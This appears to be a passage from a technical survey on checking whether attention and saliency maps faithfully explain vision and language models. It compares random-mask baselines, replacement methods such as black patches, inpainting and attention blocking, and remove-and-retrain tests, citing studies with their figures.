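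Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, measured how much a compact mask reduces accuracy when it misses the evidence. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning, on 524 questions about details in high-resolution pictures from two benchmarks, V\* and TreeBench. They based the masks on boxes marking the evidence for each question, not on an attention map. Accuracy was 37.0% with the evidence masked and 59.2% with a region of equal area masked elsewhere, a difference of 22.1 points (95% interval 17.2 to 27.1).

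The control mask lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points relative to the original pictures, with an interval that included zero. Hiding that much of the picture was almost harmless when the evidence stayed visible, so nearly all the damage from masking the evidence came from losing the evidence. These figures don't test any map, but they give a standard for judging one. If a map reliably finds the evidence, masking the areas it highlights should lower accuracy by about as much as masking the evidence did.

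The gap was 27.6 points for boxes that covered less than 0.21% of the picture and 13.7 points for boxes above 2.4%. The mix of questions may explain part of this pattern. The gap was 38.7 points on V\*, which asks about single small objects, and 12.6 on TreeBench, where questions relate several objects and accuracy was lower to begin with.

Wang and colleagues place their control region away from the evidence, so it measures the damage from masking alone. This makes it slightly easier to beat than a random block, which sometimes covers the evidence and so measures what a map would achieve by luck.

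### Position and content

A tester can check whether position explains a result by using a mask based only on position. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) notes that the important objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to be near the centre. People in that study judged how covering part of a picture would affect a unit inside an image model. For comparison, the study scored several simple strategies on the same task, based on distance from the centre, the main object, how little contrast the covered area had, or where people usually look. Each of these strategies could also be used to choose the mask in a removal test.

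Researchers studying eye movements faced the same difficulty. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) compares ways of scoring programs that predict where people look in a picture. A blob in the middle already approximates average viewing behaviour in the laboratory well. One score corrects for this by taking its comparison points from other images, so that predicting the centre gives a program no advantage. Another measures how much information a prediction adds to a centre map. A removal test could similarly use other images by masking each picture with the attention map from a different picture. The substituted map would have the typical position and shape of the model's maps, so if the picture's own map did better, it would contain something specific to that picture.

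Content can be just as misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four kinds of heat map with random orders and with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines. The edge detector doesn't use the model, but its maps look much like the heat maps that do. They tested a small convolutional network on 10,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and removed up to 100 pixels from each. None of the four methods uses attention, but the results are relevant to any map that follows outlines.

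The edge detector did poorly, as it should, when Tomsett and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, but it was among the best methods when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. Two of the real methods did worse than a random order. Tomsett and colleagues attribute the edge detector's success to the fact that it ranks large areas of even colour lowest. Replacing a patch of sky with the dataset's average colour removes little that the model could use.

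An attention map that happens to be faint on blank background could therefore do well in the test that masks the lowest-ranked regions first. Beating a random order in that test is weak evidence that the map's ranking is faithful unless the map also beats an edge detector.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies heat maps for programs that detect AI-generated pictures. Every run includes random noise, a centred blob and an edge map, and the paper accepts a heat map only if it beats the best of these simple alternatives. Random noise was the hardest to beat on the fall in the detector's score, while the blob or the edge map, depending on the run, was the hardest to beat on locating the edited part of a picture. A tester can't know beforehand which simple mask will be hardest to beat, so it makes sense to include several.

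### The number of draws

The accuracy of a random run depends partly on chance. With one random 5 by 5 block per picture and 200 pictures like the one above, about 22 blocks will cover their target, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If covering a target always turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the run's accuracy will have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Averaging 20 runs reduces this to 0.5 points.

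DeYoung and colleagues averaged results over ten random rankings for each ERASER dataset. Tomsett and colleagues used 100 random pixel orders and drew a 95% interval around the mean result, which shows whether a saliency map outperforms random ordering by more than the noise in the comparison.

Luck matters more when researchers use one random draw for the whole dataset, as they do when comparing sets of attention heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, selected sets of 100 heads that attend strongly to the relevant part of an image, and compared them with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. In one test, they forced the heads to attend either to the picture with the correct answer or to a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84.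 One of the selected sets scored 0.148, and its 20 random counterparts averaged 0.147. If it had been compared with only one random set, it could have appeared much better or much worse than random.

To express this uncertainty, they rank the selected set among the random ones. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high,

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

The number of random draws limits how small $p$ can be. The minimum is 0.5 with one draw, 0.09 with 10, 0.048 with 20 and 0.01 with 100. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 ways of selecting heads and corrected for the number of tests, which requires a smaller $p$, so they used 250 random sets for their two strongest results.

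Those results came from a different test, in which they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. The set of heads that had steered no better than chance now scored 0.126, higher than all 250 random sets, which averaged about zero. The effect remained when they also matched the random heads for the amount of attention given to the image. This supports a version of the claim about the mechanism, because the intervention acts on particular heads and leaves the image unchanged. However, the result applies to 100 heads as a group, not to any one attention map.

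Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind. Disabling four heads that attend strongly to the evidence lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while disabling four random heads in the same layers lowered it to 73.5%. Their interval for the difference, 10.9 to 15.5 points, accounts for variation between questions but not between choices of random heads, although the latter would have to be large to close the 13-point gap.

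### Uncertainty between pictures

The effect of masking also varies between pictures, often by more than it varies between maps. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, masked the top 5% of pixels according to six kinds of heat map. On one network, the average fall in confidence ranged only from 0.134 to 0.141, with standard deviations of about 0.25 across pictures. They used paired tests to compare the maps on each picture, which removes the variation caused by some pictures being more sensitive to masking than others. Even so, none of the other five methods differed significantly from their own on that network. A random comparison would not have settled which map was best either, since several maps can beat random masking by the same margin.

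*Explaining AI-Image Detection* uses the paired comparison to decide whether a map works. For each picture, it subtracts the drop caused by the best simple mask from the drop caused by the map. It then resamples these differences 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for their average. The map passes only if the whole interval is above zero.

A narrow interval around an average is little evidence about any single map. With 10,000 pictures, Tomsett and colleagues' averages were very precise, but the ranking of the methods changed from picture to picture. They measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is identical for every picture and 0 if the rankings agree no more than by chance. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. People who use alpha often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Trusting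 the map for a particular scan therefore requires a comparison on that scan, with enough random masks to show the spread.

An attention map may fail to beat the random comparison because it is no more faithful than that comparison, or because the test was too weak to detect a difference. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* separates the two possibilities by calculating the smallest effect it could detect with its number of charts. Few removal tests of attention include this figure, so their null results are hard to interpret.

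### Random order in an industrial audit

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared heat maps with a random ordering of pixels. They trained four models to classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using 64-by-64-pixel maps that mark which chips failed. For a vision transformer, they made heat maps with attention rollout. For the other three models, they used Grad-CAM, which combines a network's late feature maps according to their gradients. They then set pixels to zero in the heat map's order of importance and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. For the random comparison, they set pixels to zero in random order instead, using 198 wafers and one trained copy of each model.

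| Model | Heat map | Deletion area, heat map | Deletion area, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |
| Swin (transformer with local attention) | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet (convolutional) | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |

A score of 0.486 is about what a random order achieves, but without the last column a reader might take it for a mediocre but real result. Jia and colleagues give no interval for these comparisons, but individual ResNet scores had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the average over 198 wafers has a standard error of about 0.02. The ResNet map's lead over random is 0.012, which is smaller than the standard error and could be noise. DenseNet's map scores 0.036 worse than random, which could also be noise. Rollout's lead of 0.259 is too large to be noise.

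The ResNet's failure was easy to miss by eye because the heat map seemed to follow the defects when it was overlaid on the wafer. Viewed alone, the map showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every class of defect.

The test can detect a good map of the ResNet. RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of the input thousands of times, reached 0.091 on the same ResNet under the same test, much better than Grad-CAM. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common masking tests often fail to separate real maps from random pixels, and suggests that unnatural inputs may be the cause. That problem doesn't explain Grad-CAM's result here, because the same test gave RISE a much better score.

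The transformer divides each wafer into a 16 by 16 grid, so rollout's top pixels come in small squares, while the random order scatters single pixels. This compactness could favour rollout for the reason in the worked example, but it can't alone explain rollout's lead, because Grad-CAM on the same transformer also works on that grid and scored 0.492, no better than random. Training luck can't explain the lead either, since rollout scored between 0.188 and 0.223 in three separately trained copies of the transformer.

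Image content is a more serious alternative explanation. The failed chips are visible in the input, and rollout's maps had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with them, compared with 0.04 or less for the Grad-CAM maps of the other models. A mask that removed failed chips first, without using any model, might do as well as rollout. If it did, the audit would still support the claim about the region, since removing those pixels clearly hurt the model's performance, but it would give no reason to think that rollout had revealed anything particular to this transformer.

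### Comparisons that are harder to beat

One way to test for such information is to use the map of another model trained on the same task. If model A loses no more confidence when masked with its own map than with model B's, the map may describe what is useful for the task in general rather than what A uses. Jia and colleagues' four models and single set of wafers would suit this test well. The ResNet and DenseNet had nearly the same accuracy, but their Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted the same quarter of a wafer.

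A map made for a different answer is another demanding comparison. Williamson and colleagues generated heat maps for each network's first and second choices and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped. For Grad-CAM, they found no sign that the typical overlap was below half on three of the four networks they tested on ImageNet. A map with this much overlap can easily beat random masking because it highlights the main object, yet still fail to explain why the model preferred one label to the other. Raw attention in an image classifier is the same for every answer, but in a vision-language model a tester could use the attention from a different question about the same picture.

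For questions about a named object, an object detector can supply the mask. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses one to measure how much vision-language models depend on the relevant part of an image. If the question is "Is there a spoon in the image?", the procedure extracts the word "spoon", uses a detector to draw a box around the spoon and another program to trace its outline, and then blurs the outlined area. If an attention map does more damage than this mask at equal area, it must include something the model uses beyond the named object, such as the table setting around the spoon. A map that only does equal damage may still be faithful, because the model may depend only on the spoon, but the user would have learned as much from a detector with no access to the model.

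Detectors can also fail to find a box, so the tester needs a rule for those cases. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* blurs the whole picture, which happened in under 3% of cases on two benchmarks and about 19% on a third that contains many charts. A comparison with attention maps would need to leave those cases out, because blurring the whole picture removes far more than masking a small region.

Low-attention regions can also serve as the comparison, but they usually make the test easy to pass. If the map has any merit, its lowest-ranked patches contain less evidence than random patches do, and many will be blank wall or sky. It is more informative to mask a low-attention region that resembles the highlighted one, such as a bottle of similar size and contrast next to the mug that the question is about. If masking the mug changes the answer and masking the bottle doesn't, size, position and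 detail are unlikely to explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues apply a similar comparison to the attention weights themselves. For the heads that best locate the evidence, they compare attention on the relevant object with attention on an equal area of background, so an even split would give the object a share of 0.50. The object's share was 0.77 when the model was stating a fact about it in the first half of its reasoning, but 0.50 at the token that gave the final answer. An attention map drawn from the answer token would therefore have missed the object even in heads that had found it earlier, and a removal test of that map would give little evidence about what the model had attended to while reasoning.

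## What is put in place of the removed input

A tester who removes inputs, whether attended or random, has to put something in their place. A convolutional network takes a complete rectangle of pixels, so testers remove a patch by painting over it, usually in black. Few training photographs contain black squares, so the altered picture is an out-of-distribution input. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of useful information or the presence of the squares.

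Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show how strong that response can be. They blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", and was wrong whether they removed the most relevant, least relevant or random patches. Across many pictures, blacking out a random half of the patches pushed the predictions towards a few classes such as "maze" and "carton".

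Replacing removed patches with black squares can ruin a removal test. Jain and colleagues removed the patches ranked highest by four sets of LIME explanations: the network's own, those of a second copy trained from a different starting point, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. The network's prediction changed about equally often in all four cases. Comparing against random removal doesn't fix this problem, because the black squares do so much damage in both runs that a good map can add little more.

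Masking can also bias the model towards one particular answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant tissue and leave the tumour visible. A map that highlighted the irrelevant tissue would get a high comprehensiveness score on this scan. On a healthy scan, the same bias would keep the model confident in "healthy" whatever the tester removed, so even a faithful map could score badly.

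Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. They object instead that the model never learned during training how to respond to the replacement, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

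One example is a BERT model trained to judge single words as positive or negative. If the tester replaces the word with a mask token, every test compares the original word with a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in the training data for this task. Suppose the model gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one training run gives the mask token 0.60, comprehensiveness (the drop in probability) is 0.35. If another run gives it 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.75, even though both models may have learned the same thing about "wonderful".

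### Ways of removing an input

Hase and colleagues compare five ways to remove a word from text: deleting it, swapping it for a mask token, replacing its vector with zeros, averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitute words, and leaving it in place but stopping the model from attending to it. They found that some methods produce stranger inputs than others. But a natural-looking input isn't necessarily neutral, since deleting "not" from "not a dreadful film" leaves an ordinary phrase with the opposite meaning.

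Averaging over several methods, as Liu and colleagues did, makes a result depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it also hides any disagreement between the methods.

Painting part of an image black can fail to remove any information. *LibraGrad* (2024) gives the example of a black drawing on a white background, which hardly changes when the tester paints its lines black. A transformer might also use a patch to store intermediate results, and it can still do so when the patch is black. The dataset's average colour is a less extreme replacement, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that no fixed colour is certain to remove information. It recommends blurring and inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap with realistic content.

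Inpainting has its own problem because it can restore the evidence the tester removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, but when the tester removes it, the inpainting model uses the rest of the image to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's answer doesn't change, so the faithful map fails the test. A map that wrongly highlighted the dog would also fail, since the inpainting model would replace the dog with snow.

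The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, according to earlier evidence cited in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026). For example, if a map follows a dog's outline exactly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole.

Transformers also allow attention blocking, in which the tester sets the attention scores for a patch to minus infinity before the softmax. The patch then gets exactly zero weight, and the total is shared among the other patches. Doing this in every head of every layer gives the same result as leaving the patch out of the input, provided the other patches keep their original position labels. When Jain and colleagues removed patches from a vision transformer's input this way, the model usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. LIME explanations made for that model now did better than the other three sets,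 and removing the patches picked by random explanations changed few answers.

| Method | What may remain | How unusual the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a word | Clues in the rest of the sentence | Often ungrammatical, sometimes fluent with a new meaning |
| Mask token | The word's position | Very unusual if the model's training for the task had no such tokens |
| Black or white pixels | Anything that was already that colour | Usually very unusual, with false edges |
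| Average colour | Anything close to that colour | Less extreme, but still with false edges |
| Blur | Large shapes and colours | Fairly mild |
| Inpainting | Whatever the surroundings imply | Often looks natural |
| Attention blocking | Information that has already reached other patches | No false pixels, but a gap in the input |

### How the replacement changes the ranking

The choice of replacement matters even for a model with no hidden layers and no unusual behaviour. Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. If input $i$ has value $x_i$ and weight $w_i$, replacing it with the value $r$ lowers the output by

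$$\text{drop}_i = w_i\,(x_i - r)$$

Suppose a picture has two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Pixel A has brightness 0.5 and weight 4, and pixel B has brightness 0.9 and weight 2. The output is the weighted sum of the brightnesses, 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8.

| Replacement value | Drop from replacing A | Drop from replacing B | Pixel a good map should rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
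| Black (0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | A |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 0.8 | B |
| White (1) | −2.0 | −0.2 | B |

When the replacement is black, the deletion test favours a map that puts A first. When it is grey, replacing A does nothing because A is already grey, so the test favours the map that puts B first. When it is white, replacing either pixel raises the output, and B comes first only because replacing it raises the output less. If the tester adds random noise to a pixel instead of overwriting it, the expected change in output depends only on the pixel's weight, not its brightness.

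None of these results is a mistake, because how much pixel A matters depends on what replaces it. An attention map contains no information about the replacement, so one map can't rank the pixels correctly for every replacement. The claim about the ranking is therefore incomplete unless it includes the replacement used.

In larger models the effect is harder to predict. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 with up to 11 replacements, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion area changed so much between replacements that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. The deletion rankings were just as unstable for a vision transformer, which has attention maps, unlike a ResNet-50.

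Insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet-50, but because of a flaw in the test. An insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of the replacement, and about 80% of the insertion score built up while the picture was still out of distribution. A map therefore scores well mostly by quickly making the picture look normal to the model. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from pictures that were still fairly normal. Subtracting one area from the other, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does, didn't produce stable rankings either.

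They also measured how much information each replacement removed, by the fall in the model's output scores, and how strange it made the pictures, by their distance from the nearest training picture in the model's internal features. The replacements that removed more information made stranger pictures. Several weren't neutral even on their own, since the ResNet-50 confidently predicted a class for a picture made of nothing else.

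One proposed solution is to search for a picture that sets all the activations just before the model's last layer to zero, and to use its pixels as the replacement. This gave a better balance between the two measures. But the picture looks very different for different models, so a tester who compares two models this way uses different replacement pixels for each.

### Four kinds of removal on breast scans

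Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study is especially useful here because it applies several replacements and attention blocking to the same transformer. The data are 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The study used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, with no patient in more than one group. A pretrained vision transformer processes each three-dimensional scan as a stack of slices, and a second transformer combines the results into a prediction.

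The comparison covers seven explanation methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention, with each slice's map weighted by the attention the second transformer gives that slice. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies the gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

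For each map, the experiment removed patches in steps of 5%, highest-ranked first, and measured the area under the confidence curve. A lower area means that confidence fell faster. Patches were removed in four ways: replacing them with "black", with "white", or with the darkest value in the scan itself, and blocking attention to them. "Black" and "white" were ten standard deviations below and above the mean, beyond any value in the test scans.

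| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best method beat random order by only 0.009 with black patches, where their 95% intervals overlapped, and by 0.176 with attention blocking. The scores of the two best methods barely changed between the two replacements, while the score for random order rose by 0.157. So the replacement mainly changed how much harm random removal did. Extreme black patches badly damaged the prediction wherever they were placed, so a good map could do little better than random order.

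Poolpol and colleagues conclude that attention blocking is the more reliable test. The table supports this when blocking is compared with black patches, but filling patches with the scan's own darkest value did nearly as well as blocking, with a lead of 0.153. Much of the trouble with "black" therefore seems to come from the extreme value rather than from overwriting pixels. A wide gap between methods also doesn't prove that the test ranks them correctly, since nobody knows which patches this model used.

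The ranking of the methods changed less than the gaps between their scores. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places in every column, though not always in the same order. The order in the middle is uncertain, partly because the study reports GMAR's score under attention blocking as 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

Last-layer attention and rollout were tested only with attention blocking, where they scored 0.407 and 0.413 (lower is better). Both are clearly better than random order, whose 95% interval is 0.479 to 0.546. This is good evidence for the claim about the region, at least on average, but both maps did much worse than Grad-CAM, which scored 0.336.

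That comparison is partly unfair to attention, because Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class and attention doesn't. To remove this difference, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's score to 0.475 and gradient attention rollout's to 0.409. The best of the averaged methods, Grad-SAM, scored 0.403, about the same as last-layer attention.

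Much of the gradient methods' advantage therefore seems to come from being computed for a specific class. But the averaged versions also ignore the sign of the gradients, so the loss of class information may not account for the whole change. The class-specific map is still the relevant one for a doctor who wants to know why the model predicted "malignant" and not "benign".

The study covers one task and one model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The model was better at telling malignant scans from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Poolpol and colleagues point out that an explanation should be faithful to a poor model too, but a stronger model might rely on different parts of the scan, and the methods might then rank differently.

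### Checking the replacement with random rankings

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose testing the replacement itself by giving the inputs random importance scores, removing inputs from the highest score down, and then repeating the test from the lowest score up. Random scores contain no information, so the two accuracy curves should coincide. If they don't, the test is creating a difference unrelated to the explanation.

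One study compared three ways to replace removed values, using nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings (electrical activity of the brain). The first sets the values to zero, and the second fills them in from their neighbours. The third, the study's own method, is called AIM. It makes an adversarial copy of the input, with small changes calculated to make the model fail. The changes are just large enough to bring accuracy on the full copy close to chance. The tester then replaces each removed value with the corresponding value from this copy.

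With AIM, the average gap between the two random curves was between 0.000 and 0.003 for every type of input, on a scale where 1 is the accuracy lost when the whole input is replaced. Replacing with zeros produced a gap of up to 0.126 (on time windows of EEG recordings), and filling in from neighbours produced one of up to 0.088 (on sound spectrograms). But zeros also passed on images, with a gap of −0.001.

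A small gap on this check doesn't show that the inputs look normal to the model. The same reasoning holds for any replacement, however strange, so the gap should always approach zero with enough random rankings. A large gap suggests too few random rankings or a fault in the procedure.

In the image results, replacing the top-ranked inputs with zeros caused an average of 76.2% of the possible accuracy loss for Grad-CAM and 76.3% for random rankings. Zeros had passed the random check, yet this half of the test couldn't distinguish Grad-CAM from chance. With AIM, the averages were 72.4% for Grad-CAM and 52.7% for random rankings. As with the black patches on breast scans, the problem was the damage done by random removal.

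A further check compares how the explanation methods rank when the tester removes the highest-ranked inputs first with how they rank when the lowest-ranked go first. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature. On ImageNet, replacing inputs with zeros gave correlations between the two rankings of −0.62 to −0.31, so methods that did well in one direction tended to do badly in the other. Filling in from neighbours gave more consistent rankings than AIM for all three ImageNet models, although Hsieh and colleagues note that leftover information can make rankings agree.

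AIM's replacement values push the model towards an error, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model is sensitive to those inputs, but not that their original content supported the answer. Because gradients determine the adversarial changes, the test may also favour gradient-based explanations. All the models tested were convolutional networks, and none of the explanations was an attention map, so AIM's value for testing attention is still unknown.

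### What attention blocking can't fix

Attention blocking avoids adding false pixels, but it can still put a model in an unfamiliar state. Blocking a token that held two thirds of a head's attention triples the head's other weights. Sridhar and colleagues measured how far the mix of a model's answers shifts when they remove random parts of the input. On one of their medical image datasets, the shift was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with the average colour and 0.150 with attention blocking. For scale, a two-class model whose answers moved from an even split to about 78:22 would score 0.17. Blocking may not be harmless elsewhere, despite the good results Jain and colleagues had on ImageNet.

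A more basic limit is that other tokens may already hold information from the patch whose token is blocked. If the tester blocks a patch only inside the language model of a vision-language model, anything the vision encoder has copied from that patch to other tokens remains available. Blocking the patch starting at the encoder's first layer would prevent this.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) show how much information about an object can survive when its image tokens are replaced. They used photographs in which the object's position is known. Just before the language model, they replaced every token that overlapped the object by even a pixel with an average token. They then widened the replaced area by one or two rings of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often each model still named the object.

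| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| The object's own | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| The object's own and one ring | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| The object's own and two rings | 10.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% |

Replacing the neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy further, even though they covered no part of the object. The larger number of replaced tokens can't explain this, because replacing a random 32% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than three points in every model. Guessing from the background is also an unlikely explanation, since Schaumlöffel and colleagues selected pictures in which the models failed to identify the object after an inpainting program had removed it. The encoder had probably passed some information about the object to the tokens around it.

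Most of the information about an object seems to stay in that object's tokens. Replacing them caused by far the largest loss, and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also found that removing an object's tokens greatly reduced a model's ability to identify it. A large drop after blocking a region is therefore decent evidence that the region mattered, but a small drop is harder to interpret because the model may have used copies of the information in other tokens.

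The result also depends on which layers the tester blocks. Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the object's tokens in four layers at a time. In the LLaVA models, this did the most harm in the early and middle layers and almost none in the late ones, while InternVL was most affected in its middle and later layers. The information needed from the object had probably already reached LLaVA's text tokens by the late layers. Someone who blocked only those layers could wrongly conclude that the model had never used the object.

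## Training the model on masked inputs

Attention blocking and carefully chosen replacement values make a masked input less unusual, but the model has still not been trained on inputs with missing words or patches. Some researchers therefore change the training. Some remove the top-ranked words or patches from every example in the dataset and train a new model on what is left. Others train the model under study on randomly masked inputs and then run an ordinary removal test on it.

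### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed "remove and retrain" (ROAR). They trained an image classifier and used it to compute an importance map for every training and test picture. They then replaced the top-ranked pixels of each picture with the average colour, trained a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measured its accuracy on the altered test pictures. They did this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five models at each level, and compared the results with those from removing random pixels. Accuracy should fall more when the removed pixels are chosen by a better map.

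A ResNet-50 had 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet pictures, but 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random. Retraining on such masked pictures raised accuracy to 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with masked pictures, not from a lack of usable information.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

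On photographs, three common gradient-based methods did no better than random removal under ROAR, and usually worse. The study didn't include attention maps.

### Why recomputing the importance matters

If accuracy stays high after retraining, the map may have highlighted useless inputs, or the evidence may be redundant. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this ambiguity with Recursive ROAR, a version of ROAR for text. Their example of redundant evidence is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it."

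Suppose the model relies on "great", and a faithful map ranks "great" first and "movie" second. The review has ten tokens, counting the full stops, so ROAR masks "great" at 10% and both words at 20%. A retrained model can still use "liked" to classify the review as positive, so its accuracy hardly falls and ROAR fails to show that the map is faithful. In Recursive ROAR, the tester masks "great", retrains the model, and computes a new map from the retrained model. That model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful map ranks "liked" first, and the next step masks it.

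The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the intact texts and compute the importance of every token.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with a mask token.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Compute the importance again with the new model and mask another 10%, leaving the earlier masks in place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no tokens remain.

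A parallel run masks random tokens. The score compares the two performance curves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the map's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and the fully masked level}}$$

Suppose accuracy starts at 90% and falls to 50% when every token is masked. With half the tokens masked, it is 80% under random masking and 60% when the map chooses the tokens. If straight lines connect these points, the area between the two curves is 10 and the area between the random-masking curve and the 50% level is 25, so the score is 10/25, or 40%. A negative score means masking by the map reduced accuracy less than random masking did.

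Madsen and colleagues used eight datasets: two of film reviews (IMDB and SST), two of hospital notes (anaemia and diabetes), the sentence pairs of SNLI, and three bAbI tasks whose questions require one, two or three facts. They tested two architectures: RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, and the recurrent classifier with one attention step from Jain and Wallace's study. They tested attention as an explanation only on the recurrent classifier, because there is no agreed way to combine RoBERTa's many heads into one map. The table gives scores in per cent. The integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

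| Dataset | Attention, recurrent | Gradient, recurrent | Integrated gradients, recurrent | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI, one fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
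| bAbI, two facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI, three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Attention did better than random masking on all eight datasets, though only narrowly on anaemia, where the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.5. It did clearly worse than integrated gradients on SST. The study's main finding is that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. On SNLI, for example, integrated gradients did worse than random masking for the recurrent model but better than every other method tested for RoBERTa. Attention's good results in a recurrent classifier therefore do not predict how well attention maps would do in a transformer.

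Attention does much better in these results than in ERASER, where it often barely beat random words. The tests differ in their models and also in what they evaluate. A Recursive ROAR score evaluates a series of ten maps from ten successive models, but a user normally sees only the first map. Performance usually fell most when the first 10% or 20% of tokens were masked, so the evidence for the claim about the ranking is strongest for the tokens near the top.

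Label leakage may also have helped attention in the comparison with gradients. The gradient methods explain the correct label, so which tokens are masked depends on that label. If the tester masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any visible "bad" marks a review as positive, and the retrained model can learn this. RoBERTa's performance on the three-fact questions even rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more. The recurrent model computes its attention weights without reference to a label, so leakage probably lowers the measured faithfulness of attention less than that of the gradient methods.

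### Is it still the same model?

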